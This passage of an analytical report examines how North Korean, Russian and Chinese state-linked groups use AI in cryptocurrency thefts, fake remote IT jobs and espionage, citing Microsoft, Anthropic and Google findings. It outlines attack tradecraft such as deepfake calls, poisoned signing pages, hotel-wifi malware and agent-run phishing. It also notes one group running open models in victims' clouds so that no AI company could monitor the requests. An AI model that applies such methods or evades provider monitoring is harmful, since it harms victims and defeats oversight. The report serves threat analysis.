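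The thieves often start by deceiving a person. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign called FaceStealer that, according to US officials, brought North Korean hackers more than $400 million in 18 months. The hackers took over the account of someone the target knew and used it to propose a video call. During the call, they played recordings of earlier victims to make the meeting look well attended, then pretended there was a technical fault and offered malware as the fix. They also recorded the new victim so they could deceive that person's contacts. In some cases they used AI to make deepfakes of prominent figures in the industry, but they evidently relied heavily on recordings of real people.

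Malware on an employee's computer gives the hackers that employee's access, and they work from there towards the systems that approve transfers. Microsoft thinks AI coding tools have helped several North Korean groups write and disguise such malware. Nobody has publicly shown what AI did, if anything, in the Binance theft of 29 October 2026, the largest so far. Binance first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop and later found "additional points of breach" (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The attacker destroyed tools and traces along the way, so investigators may never find out whether or how AI was used.

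The transfer takes little time. According to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, an analysis by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, about $6.36 billion left Binance's wallets, most of it within roughly 20 minutes. No public account describes AI being used at this stage. A language model would probably add little, since an ordinary program can send prepared transfers much faster.

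The hackers then have to hide where the money came from before anyone can block it. They swap coins for other coins, move them between blockchains and split them among thousands of wallets. After the Binance theft, the tracing company Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions on 11 blockchains, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Getting through 12,000 wallets at that pace would take about three and a half days without a break, which suggests automation. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought it was probably conventional software supervised by people, not an AI agent. Chainalysis, another tracing company, similarly found that TraderTraitor's programs had the next step ready whenever money arrived in a wallet.

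Conversion to cash may not involve North Koreans. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. If Barnhart is right, Chinese criminals make many of the ledger transactions that look North Korean, and North Korea receives less than the reported amount stolen. In that case, AI would increase North Korea's income at this stage only if the launderers used it or if it got the group a better price.

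### The Bybit theft

Investigators have reconstructed the theft from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, in more detail than most such thefts. Bybit kept a large stock of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a wallet that required several managers to sign each transfer. They signed through a web page provided by another company, Safe.

In early February 2025 the hackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and used the developer's access to alter Safe's web page so that it worked maliciously only when Bybit used it. On 21 February Bybit's managers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets. The approval actually gave the hackers control of one wallet, from which they took about 400,000 ether. Minutes later they restored the web page.

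Published figures for the loss range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion. Five days after the theft, the FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, which Microsoft calls Jade Sleet. Bybit borrowed enough ether to cover its customers' balances and kept paying withdrawals. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in early March that the thieves had already converted most of the stolen ether to bitcoin. By his count, about 77% of the money was still traceable, 20% could no longer be traced, and companies had frozen 3%.

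The public accounts of the investigation mention no AI. The thieves needed access through one well-placed developer, about two and a half weeks, and a good understanding of how Bybit approved its transfers. A theft of over a billion dollars was therefore possible without AI, at least in early 2025, so the size of later thefts does not by itself show that AI made them possible.

### Microsoft's scale of AI adoption

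On 29 October 2026, the day of the Binance theft, the company published Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), the most detailed public study of how these groups use AI. It ranks eight groups on four stages, from "emerging", for experiments, to "operationalized", where AI is part of the whole workflow. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), a summary of the study, gives these positions:

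| Stage | Groups | Examples of what Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | None | |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet | Possible AI-generated voice and video |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet | Fake telecom companies, lure files in bulk, better malware |
| Operationalized | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet | Fake recruiters, a system for hiding malware in private code stores, false identities for remote workers |

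Jade Sleet's June campaign is the example closest to the big thefts. Between 8 and 12 June, the group posed as recruiters for an AI-powered blockchain intelligence company and approached people in blockchain, AI, cybersecurity and recruitment. It then repeated this with two more front companies. Each had its own web domains and social media profiles, and the recruiters seemed to know the industry. Microsoft inferred from the speed and variety of the campaign that the group had used generative AI to learn about its targets and reach more of them.

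Onyx Sleet left more concrete evidence. Microsoft found over 100 lure files, documents designed to get targets to open them, that the group had made in August and September with details specific to the target. Dozens were created within minutes of one another, and Microsoft thought it highly likely that an AI platform had produced them. The timing rules out a person typing each one, but a program that fills names into a template can also produce dozens of files in minutes, so the timing fits this older method better than Microsoft's wording implies. The group sent the lures to users in South Korea, not necessarily to steal money.

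Microsoft first saw Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet using ARTEX in late October, and took this as a sign that North Korea will adopt new AI tools as soon as they appear. Microsoft did not tie their use of ARTEX to a cryptocurrency theft, and the FBI blames a different group for Bybit and Binance.

Microsoft also concluded that people still direct the operations and that none is fully autonomous. A group can still be at the top stage of the scale, which measures how much of its routine involves AI, not how autonomous its operations are or how much AI improves its capabilities.

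Change within 2026 was still rapid. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described early experiments with agents but said that Microsoft had not yet seen them used at scale, because they were unreliable and put operations at risk. On a podcast that Microsoft (2026) released the same month, its analyst Greg Schlomer named two groups connected with remote workers as the earliest adopters. Schlomer thought their loose organisation gave operators more freedom to try new tools, and contrasted them with groups such as Jade Sleet. By October, Microsoft placed Jade Sleet at the same stage as those early adopters. Some of this shift may reflect closer scrutiny by Microsoft, but Jade Sleet's June campaign suggests a real change.

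### How much North Korea has stolen

Estimates of the stolen money differ because each organization has to decide which thefts were North Korean and what the coins were worth at the time. For 2024, Chainalysis estimated $1.34 billion and the MSMT at least $1.19 billion. For 2025, Chainalysis estimated $2.02 billion, close to the $2 billion figure Gabbard gave Congress, while the MSMT counted $1.65 billion through the end of September.

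TRM Labs counted $643 million in cryptocurrency stolen by North Korean hackers in the first half of 2026, about two thirds of what hackers stole worldwide, according to a Thai news item, RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*. Most of that came from two thefts in April: $285 million from Drift and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO, both platforms where software, not company staff, handles customers' trades. In September the exchange Bitget lost $351.6 million by its own first count, a figure it later raised to over $387 million. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*, reported the theft as the year's largest to that point. A later theft from Binance raised TRM Labs' total for the year to $7.4 billion by 30 October.

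The Binance loss alone equals 22% of North Korea's economic output in 2025, according to Lee. For comparison, the table subtracts the largest theft from each year's total. The $308 million figure for DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, comes from the FBI.

| Year | Total stolen | Largest theft | Its share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.34 billion (Chainalysis) | DMM Bitcoin, $308 million | 23% | $1.03 billion |
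| 2025 | $2.02 billion (Chainalysis) | Bybit, $1.5 billion | 74% | $0.5 billion |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion (TRM Labs) | Binance, $6.36 billion | 86% | $1.0 billion |

The Bybit theft made up about three quarters of the 2025 total. Thefts in 2026 were even more concentrated than the table suggests. Those from Binance, Bitget, KelpDAO and Drift total about $7.3 billion, while all the other thefts that TRM Labs attributes to North Korea that year total roughly $100 million. Since 2017, the company has attributed 100 thefts worth $12.8 billion to North Korea, and five of them account for $9.1 billion.

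The figure in the right-hand column fell by half in 2025 and returned to its earlier level in 2026, although according to Microsoft, North Korean groups used much more AI in 2026 than before. The comparison is rough because it combines counts from two companies and 2026 still had two months left.

### Does AI raise the revenue?

The argument that it does has five steps, each of which depends on the one before.

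1. Large thefts usually begin with one employee or supplier who has the right access.
2. AI lets the groups approach more of these people, and more convincingly.
3. More approaches lead to more break-ins at companies that control a lot of cryptocurrency.
4. More break-ins bring in more stolen money.
5. The thieves can turn the extra money into currency that the government can spend.

The Bybit and Binance cases both support the claim about employees and suppliers. The evidence that AI increases the number of approaches is also good, since preparing three believable companies in a week by hand would take a sizeable team. There is less evidence that the approaches have become more convincing. FaceStealer worked because the invitation came from a friend's real account, which AI can't supply.

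The link between approaches and break-ins has the weakest support. According to Chainalysis, the average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026. If the 2026 total is about $7.4 billion, that average implies about 40 thefts in ten months. Chainalysis counted 47 in all of 2024, so the monthly rate has barely changed. Excluding Binance, the 2026 average falls to about $27 million, well below the 2021 figure. If AI had led to many more break-ins, one would expect more thefts, or at least larger ones apart from outliers like Binance, and these figures show neither.

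There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, thefts can come long after a break-in. FaceStealer's operators sometimes waited months before using a hijacked account to target its owner's contacts, so approaches from the summer of 2026 may lead to thefts in 2027. Second, a group can use AI to choose better targets instead of more of them. That could raise the value of a few thefts without changing the total number, which would look much like what has happened.

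However, the Bybit theft would look much the same if AI had contributed nothing and the group had simply broken into a very large exchange, so this one theft can't show whether AI helped. Jade Sleet was using AI throughout its routine work by the time Microsoft ranked it, so it would be surprising if the group prepared its biggest theft without any. TRM Labs wrote in April that its analysts had "begun to speculate" about AI tools in North Korean operations, because some attacks had involved weeks of manipulating complex blockchain mechanisms. This is still speculation, since the Bybit theft also took weeks of preparation and specialised knowledge, and nobody has found evidence of AI in it.

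The hackers must also turn the stolen cryptocurrency into usable money, which gets harder as the theft gets larger. Companies froze about 3% of the money stolen from Bybit, but 42% of the money stolen from Binance. The Binance freezes came to nearly $2.7 billion, more than North Korea stole in all of 2025. By 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026), which also announced a court action to forfeit $1.1 billion of it. That still leaves up to $3.4 billion before launderers' fees, more than twice the amount stolen from Bybit.

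The freezes depended heavily on what the thieves had taken. Much of it was in stablecoins, which a company issues and promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The issuer can block these coins. In late October the attacker still held $2.4 billion in other assets, which have no issuer to block them. The US Secret Service said that investigators had identified and frozen stolen funds within minutes. To keep more of such a theft, the group would have to convert the stablecoins even faster, using a program written and tested beforehand. AI might help to write that program, but if Robinson is right, the thieves had working automation without an AI agent controlling it.

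For a theft on the scale of Binance, laundering seems to limit income more than the number of attempts does. Very few companies hold billions of dollars' worth of coins, and a group that has already broken into one gains little from sending a thousand more phishing messages. Attempts matter more for ordinary thefts, where there are many possible victims and the sums are small enough to launder. AI has its best chance of raising revenue from these thefts, which have recently brought in between half a billion and a billion dollars a year, excluding each year's largest theft. The extra money from doubling that would be significant for North Korea, but much less than the difference between a year with a theft on the scale of Binance and a year without one.

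### Russia and Iran

Neither Russia nor Iran has a documented programme of stealing cryptocurrency to fund the state on anything like this scale. The documented cases are mostly evasion in the strict legal sense, with cryptocurrency used for payment, and they don't require an intrusion, with or without AI. Garantex, a Russian exchange that the United States sanctioned in 2022, kept operating until American, German and Finnish authorities took down its infrastructure in March 2025. A successor called Grinex then took on many of its customers. Iran has licensed bitcoin mining since 2019, which turns its cheap energy into a currency it can spend abroad, and the US Treasury has accused networks linked to the Revolutionary Guards of taking cryptocurrency for oil.

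Hackers in Russia and Iran do steal for money. It is unknown how much, if anything, the ransomware gangs that Russia tolerates pass on to the state. In August 2024, US agencies described Iranian state-linked hackers who helped ransomware gangs get into victims' networks in return for a share of the ransom payments. The agencies thought the Iranian government had probably not approved this, so the hackers presumably kept the money.

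## Sanctions evasion through remote jobs under false identities

North Korea also earns foreign currency through thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. They do at least some of the work and pass most of their pay to the state. The sums are smaller than those from the largest cryptocurrency thefts, but they arrive every month, and nobody can freeze a year of wages all at once.

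This is sanctions evasion in the strict legal sense, because the UN's 2017 order to send North Korean workers home also covers IT workers. Several governments pointed this out in the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) from IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime. The US Treasury can fine a company for violating sanctions without proving that it knew whom it was paying, so a deceived employer is at some risk too.

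### Workers, hosts and launderers

Many of the workers live in North Korea, China and Russia, and others in Southeast Asia and Africa. They often work in teams run by North Korean companies, so the person a manager at the hiring company is chatting with may change with the time of day. According to Greig's *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (2026), the US Treasury accuses Kim Ki Hyok, who leads a delegation in Russia, of monitoring workers there and making sure they meet earnings targets.

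Companies expect to send an American employee's laptop to an American address, so the workers pay people in the United States to run "laptop farms", homes where the host keeps company laptops switched on and online. The worker connects to the laptop from abroad and appears to the employer to be in the United States.

According to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026), the FBI found that North Koreans pay other Americans besides the hosts to appear on camera, verify identities, ship packages, take urine tests or give fingerprints. The North Koreans look for people in financial difficulty and typically pose as Chinese or other East Asian nationals, or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. Some helpers may not know whom they are working for.

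The pay usually goes to the bank account of a helper, who keeps a fee and forwards the rest to a foreign account, though some workers ask for cryptocurrency from the start. Launderers then convert the money into the form the state needs. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (March 2026) accuses Nguyen Quang Viet, who runs a company in Vietnam, of converting about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans in two years. Vitold Obertas, a Russian, allegedly carried out nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency conversions and at least $1.25 million in other currency transactions from January 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026). The state takes most of what is left, and a 2022 advisory from U.S. agencies put its share of overseas workers' wages at up to 90%.

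### Prosecutions and sanctions

American courts can't reach most of the workers, so US prosecutors have concentrated on their helpers. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for running a laptop farm that helped North Koreans get work at more than 300 US companies. Investigators searched nearly 30 laptop farms in 16 states in 2025. HR Dive reported that they also seized 29 money-laundering accounts on 30 June. The accounts together held only "tens of thousands of dollars", so the money evidently doesn't stay in them for long.

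In November 2025 the U.S. Justice Department announced cases against helpers in the United States and Ukraine. In the largest operation so far, officers searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas in September 2026. The following month, the department's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions* (2026) reported a total of about 187 seized devices, and the FBI reported 14 people charged and two arrested. The two, Americans Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena, allegedly hosted laptops and helped workers get false documents between 2019 and 2026.

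Other countries have started to act. Argentina froze assets and opened an investigation into a woman accused of laundering workers' earnings, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger, according to Greig's *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (2026).

The US Treasury has also imposed sanctions. In March 2026 it targeted six people and two companies, including the North Korean firm Amnokgang and helpers in Vietnam and Laos. In October it added ten people and the First Financial and Technical Development Center, a North Korean-controlled body in Russia. Sanctions block any property these targets have under US control and make banks warier of handling the money, but they can't bring anyone to court.

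Researchers expected the Texas raids to disrupt the scheme only briefly, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. That seems likely, because replacing a host takes one more person who needs money and has an internet connection.

### How much the jobs bring in

In March 2024 the UN Panel of Experts estimated that North Korea had more than 3,000 IT workers abroad and about 1,000 at home, who earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. The US Treasury's figure for 2024 is nearly $800 million, which would be about 60% of what Chainalysis estimates North Korea stole in cryptocurrency that year.

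The Treasury's release doesn't explain its method, but court cases allow a rough check because prosecutors usually publish how many companies hired the workers and how much money came in. The November 2025 figures come from a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *DOJ announces major enforcement actions targeting North Korean remote IT worker schemes*.

| Case | US companies | Revenue | Average per company |
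|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, sentenced July 2025 | 309 | $17 million | $55,000 |
| Helpers in the US and Ukraine, November 2025 | over 136 | $2.2 million | $16,000 |
| Bostelle and Pena, charged October 2026 | about 70 | $3 million | $43,000 |

At these averages, earning $800 million in a single year would take between 15,000 and 50,000 employers. With the Panel's figure of 4,000 workers, that is $200,000 each. Both are possible but well above what the visible cases suggest. The October 2026 sanctions named six workers in Russia who had generated over $750,000 since 2025, or about $68,000 per person per year if they started in January 2025.

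The prosecuted cases may be unrepresentative, since the best-paid workers may also be the best hidden. The total may include small freelance contracts, work outside the United States or money from extortion. There may also be more workers than the Panel thought. Even so, $800 million looks high, and the FBI's usual wording, "hundreds of millions of dollars", is safer.

When the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team published a report on North Korea's overseas labour in September 2026, North Korean state media called the team a "ghost group" backed by the United States, as Hou (2026) reported in *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*.

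### What AI does at each stage

Microsoft tracks this activity mainly as Jasper Sleet and, in *Jasper Sleet* (2025), dates the workers' use of AI to 2024. The US Treasury alleges that the First Financial and Technical Development Center helped workers use AI when applying for American jobs.

Microsoft found that Jasper Sleet used AI to generate names suited to a given culture, with matching email addresses. The group used a face-swapping app to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits for résumés. In some cases it reused one portrait, with slight changes, for several applicants, which lets investigators connect them.

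The worker uses AI to pick out the skills listed in a job advert, then adjusts the résumé, cover letter and portfolio to fit. According to the FBI, the North Koreans pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply by hand to as many jobs as possible within a set time. Manual applications may get past filters that catch automated ones, or the labour may just be cheap.

Interviews are harder to fake. Jasper Sleet has used voice-changing software to hide accents, and workers have used Claude to rehearse answers and get help during coding tests. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security firm Nisos infiltrated a cell that relied on AI in interviews and on a US laptop farm. The workers also still hire people to sit interviews for them. A stand-in with the right face and accent can satisfy an employer who insists on a live video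 call.

Once hired, a worker uses AI much as colleagues do, to translate messages, answer technical questions and write code. Teams that run several false employees also use it to keep each one's life story and writing style consistent, which IntelFusions lists among the uses that Microsoft reported in October 2026. By then Microsoft had put Jasper Sleet at the top of its scale of AI adoption.

Microsoft also discusses Coral Sleet, which is closer to an ordinary hacking group than Jasper Sleet is. It has used AI agents to build websites for fake companies, set up servers, and test and deploy malware. Microsoft found signs of AI use in the malware, such as emoji that mark successful steps and conversational comments about the code. Since April 2026, Coral Sleet has also planted malware in private code repositories, using a system that Microsoft thinks the group very probably built with an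 AI development platform.

### Workers who needed Claude to do the job

Anthropic (2025) made the boldest claim about AI in this scheme. That August, it described a large number of accounts that North Korean workers had used to get and keep technical jobs. The workers did not appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude, but they passed technical interviews and did work that satisfied their employers. Those employers included Fortune 500 companies, according to public reporting that Anthropic relied on.

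Most of the activity was routine programming. Anthropic classed 61% of it as building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% as general programming and scripting, 10% as interview preparation and 3% as work on servers and databases. It judged that about 80% of the activity was consistent with use by someone who already had a job.

North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out. In an announcement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that AI "has eliminated this constraint".

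Anthropic's evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The company could read the workers' requests but could not test what the workers knew. Its published examples, which its staff wrote to resemble real requests, include someone asking how to use Outlook and what a colleague's remark about a picnic meant. Such requests are good evidence of poor English and little experience of a Western office. They are less useful for judging programming ability, because many competent programmers now ask AI to do things they could do themselves. The sample is also skewed, since a skilled worker who seldom needed Claude would have sent few requests for Anthropic to examine.

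In a later alert, from July 2026, the governments wrote that the workers "often possess high-level skills" in IT, which seems inconsistent with the description of workers who can't debug a web page. Both descriptions could be accurate if North Korea still sends out trained programmers and has added less capable ones.

The FBI's October 2026 notice is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The FBI found that North Koreans increasingly get a job and then hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, to do the assignments for a fraction of the salary. A worker who could leave everything to an AI model would have little reason to pay a freelancer. Account bans may partly explain the hiring, since Anthropic closed the accounts it found. Some jobs may also need a person who can discuss the work with colleagues. AI has probably made training less of a constraint, but the continued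 demand for freelancers suggests that skilled people are still scarce.

### What one worker can earn

Anthropic also thought that each operator could now "likely" hold several jobs at once that would have been impossible without AI.

Suppose a remote developer's job pays $100,000 a year, helpers and launderers take a fifth, and the state takes 90% of the rest. A job held for a full year then brings the state $72,000 and the worker $8,000. Suppose also that the worker puts in 80 hours a week and that each job takes 40, with 10 spent on meetings and messages and 30 on programming.

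| | Hours per job | Jobs held | State's income per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 2 | $144,000 |
| AI cuts programming to 10 hours | 20 | 4 | $288,000 |
| AI does all the programming | 10 | 8 | $576,000 |

In this example, AI that saves two thirds of the programming time doubles the state's income. Meetings then limit how many jobs a worker can hold, since someone with eight jobs would constantly have to attend two meetings at once.

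A worker's income also depends on how long each job lasts. In the Bostelle and Pena case, employers paid an average of about $43,000 each, or roughly five months of the assumed salary. At that rate, a worker needs between four and five new jobs a year to hold two positions continuously, and more than nine to hold four. Every new job needs an identity, an interview, and usually an address and somebody to look after a laptop. AI helps with the identity and the interview but can't host a laptop, so workers depend more on helpers as AI lets them hold more jobs.

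The available figures don't show workers routinely holding several well-paid jobs. If the $68,000 a year from each of the six workers in Russia is the state's share, it corresponds to about one job in the example. The 2022 advisory from US agencies, written before generative AI was in common use, said some individuals made more than $300,000 a year, the equivalent of three of these jobs. So holding several jobs was possible without AI, at least for the most skilled.

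The larger gain may come from people who could not have held even one job before. Each would add $72,000 by keeping a single position for a year, and North Korea has many more such people than trained programmers. They would still need equipment, internet access, supervision and most of the same helpers.

### Whether a hired worker is an intruder

The main reason to call the scheme fraud is that the employer gave the worker the account, the password and the laptop, whereas an intrusion is unauthorised entry. Microsoft describes it as "misuse of legitimate access" and advises companies to treat it as an insider risk, the category for harm done by a company's own staff. Bostelle and Pena are charged with wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft, none of which requires hacking.

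American case law gives this view some support. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not broken the main federal law against hacking, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. By analogy, a programmer who opens files that the job covers does not break that law just because the salary goes to the North Korean government.

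One objection is that the employer authorised a different person, an American with a particular name and history who either does not exist or knows nothing about the job. Phishing victims also hand over valid passwords because of a lie, and the access that follows is generally called an intrusion.

Unlike someone who types a password into a fake login page, the employer chose the person it interviewed, meant to give that person access and got work in return. This defence fails when a stand-in sat the interview or a freelancer in Nigeria does the work on the same account, because the employer never chose the person using the network. Laptop farms can also involve tampering. In 2024 prosecutors charged Matthew Knoot of Nashville with damaging protected computers, among other offences, for allegedly installing unauthorised remote-access software on company laptops.

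Workers' actions after they are hired strengthen the case for treating these schemes as intrusion. In June 2025 US prosecutors charged four North Koreans with stealing cryptocurrency worth over $900,000 from two companies, after some of them had got jobs there under false identities. The US Treasury has found that workers sometimes secretly install malware on employers' networks to steal sensitive information. Others have threatened to leak company data unless they received large payments, and the FBI has documented helpers turning up in person to threaten companies that had removed workers' accounts. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among American water utilities, distinguishes workers who are there for the pay from those who also use their access to collect material for extortion.

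A worker could also pass access to one of the hacking groups. Greig mentions workers who helped with multimillion-dollar cryptocurrency thefts, which would be consistent with this, but the public cases give little detail about how workers hand over access. In the June 2025 case, the accused workers allegedly took the cryptocurrency themselves.

The most workable way to separate fraud from intrusion is by what each worker does. Someone who gets the job and does it is committing fraud, with access that the employer intended to give. It becomes an intrusion when a person the employer never dealt with uses the account, or when the worker takes or plants something that the job doesn't call for. Counting every false hire as an intrusion would add thousands of ordinary office jobs to the statistics on AI-driven hacking, although the AI in most of them is used only for tasks such as writing the employer's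 code.

In government jobs, salary may matter less than access to information. The FBI has found that the workers seek identities that would let them apply for posts requiring a US security clearance. Alger (2026) reported in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that in August 2026 the FBI was investigating how a federal agency had come to hire a North Korean. Neither the agency nor anything the worker may have read there has been publicly identified.

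## Intelligence collection

Intelligence collection means learning what others plan, own or can do, and it doesn't have to involve an intrusion. An official who reads a foreign army's published contracts is collecting intelligence, and so is a hacker who copies a defence minister's mailbox. A worker who takes a government job to learn what is in its files is also collecting intelligence, regardless of who receives the salary.

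### Four kinds of collection

States use espionage for policy and war to learn the plans and abilities of other governments, their armed forces and the companies that equip them. No treaty bans it outright in peacetime, though nearly every country punishes the foreign spies it catches. Governments also expect it of one another. After Chinese hackers took the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said in 2015, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." Governments that retaliate tend to do so diplomatically. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten members of Russia's diplomatic mission, partly over a hacking campaign that had breached nine federal agencies.

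Commercial espionage is the theft of secrets that would help a company's competitors, such as a production process or the terms of a bid. The United States has tried hardest to distinguish it from ordinary spying. In 2014 it indicted five Chinese officers, accusing them of stealing from American metal, solar and nuclear companies to benefit Chinese ones. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, and American officials have since repeatedly accused China of breaking it.

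Governments monitor dissidents whom they regard as a threat to their rule. A government's own law often allows this at home, but host countries may treat it as a crime when the dissident lives abroad. US prosecutors, for example, have charged people who tracked or harassed critics of the Chinese and Iranian governments. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. Iran has ratified it, while China has signed but not ratified it.

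Gathering public material is mostly legal, and practically every intelligence service does it. AI companies can set stricter rules than the law does. Anthropic, for example, prohibits non-consensual surveillance and profiling, so a user can lose an account for legal work. Public material can also be used to plan attacks. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes an Iran-linked user who used public ship-tracking data, satellite images and captions on military photographs to recommend ways of targeting US naval forces.

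### GTG-20006's targets

GTG-20006, the group that stole the drone files, provides the best-documented case of AI-assisted espionage to support policy and war. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The count is evidently a minimum, because the group also scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

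Two of the targets, the government technology authority in North Africa and a Southeast Asian government body concerned with shipping, were far from the war. Anthropic doesn't explain why the hackers were interested in shipping. One possibility is that Russia, which sells much of its oil to Asia, wanted to know what the region's authorities knew about its tankers.

Anthropic based its attribution on one operator's use of Russian and on methods and targets that fitted Russian state espionage. It described the attribution as consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. This is a weaker claim than naming the SVR directly. The targets are still persuasive evidence of state espionage, since few criminals would spend months on Ukrainian officials and their drone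 suppliers without trying to get money from anyone.

### How the group reached people and their mail

The group sought correspondence from most of its targets. It tricked officials into approving sign-ins to their cloud email, then took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental organisation. It also linked its own software to victims' WhatsApp accounts as a second device and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian in bulk. The software hid the signs that somebody else had read the messages. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials had conversations copied this way. In another operation, the group accessed live video from other people's cameras.

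The group targeted officials who are well protected at work when they stayed in hotels. It broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi and redirected hotel guests' connections to its own servers. Guests then saw prompts meant to get them to install malware, which had versions for computers and phones. The group combined information from their devices with guest records stolen from the hotels' management systems to decide whom to pursue. It was especially interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers.

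Microsoft described the same method in July 2026 and named it CaptiveCrunch, so Anthropic is not the only source of evidence for the hotel attacks. The idea is older than language models, though AI may have made it cheaper to run. In 2017 the security firm FireEye reported, with moderate confidence, that another Russian group, APT28, had used hotel networks to reach travellers in Europe and the Middle East.

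### What the human did

The operators used AI at every stage, but their own involvement varied. For phishing, agents chose and registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the messages and watched for victims who fell for them. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Scheduled programs ran unattended to renew stolen access and empty victims' cloud storage.

People were more involved inside a victim's network, where an operator directed Claude. Someone had to decide whether a former official's WhatsApp account was worth accessing, or whether a hotel guest was of intelligence interest.

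Claude then extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. This may have been its most useful contribution, but it is also the hardest to judge because Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the files after Claude sorted them. Nobody outside the group knows how much of the material analysts in Moscow opened, or whether they found it valuable.

### The drone-vision software

The theft from the drone industry is harder to classify than the theft of the mail. The stolen development kit is for a vision system, the software that interprets images from a drone's camera. The group took the kit apart and learned about the maker's suppliers and an unannounced product.

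Some of the results look like military intelligence. A description of how the system recognises objects could help Russian forces hide from it or confuse it. Details of the unannounced product would show what Ukraine might have next year. The list of suppliers could identify targets for hacking or missile strikes.

A Russian manufacturer could also use the files to copy the product or identify parts to buy. Western export controls are meant to prevent this, and they cover technical data and software as well as physical parts.

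Anthropic banned a user who could have used a competitor's parts list, though nothing connects them to GTG-20006. The user, whom Anthropic calls GTG-27006, said they were a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. They had Claude find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods, and draft enquiries that concealed who would use them. The orders included German magnetic sensors and several thousand solar wafers made for spacecraft. In briefings to a director, the user described the purpose as getting around European trade controls.

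The drone files need not fit into one category, because an electronic-warfare unit and a factory can both use them. Given the group's other targets, espionage is the better description of the theft itself. It would also become sanctions evasion, in the wide sense, if a Russian manufacturer used the files. Establishing that would take evidence from outside the network, such as a captured drone with a design that matches them.

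### Chinese and other cases from Google

Google's reports cover a different part of this activity because they draw on hackers' use of Gemini as well as on Google's work for intrusion victims. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Temp.HEX, a China-based group, had used Gemini and other AI tools to compile details about particular people, including some in Pakistan, and about separatist organisations in several countries. Google did not see the group attack those people directly, but soon afterwards the group included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign. Another Chinese group, APT31, posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse weaknesses in specific American targets.

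By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had also seen a suspected Chinese group use two AI agent tools against a Japanese technology company and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. One tool kept a running record of the target's systems and used it to choose its next step, and the other looked for weaknesses and checked them. Google described reconnaissance and testing but did not report that the group stole anything.

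UNC6508, also linked to China, comes closest to commercial espionage. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, a summary of Google's September report, describes a multi-year campaign against academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. According to Ynet's *Google*, a news story about the same report, the group was after intellectual property and AI research. It also installed openly available AI models in the victims' cloud systems, so the victims paid for the computing and no AI company could monitor the requests. The American distinction between commercial and national-security spying is hard to apply to an institution that both studies medicine and works for the military.

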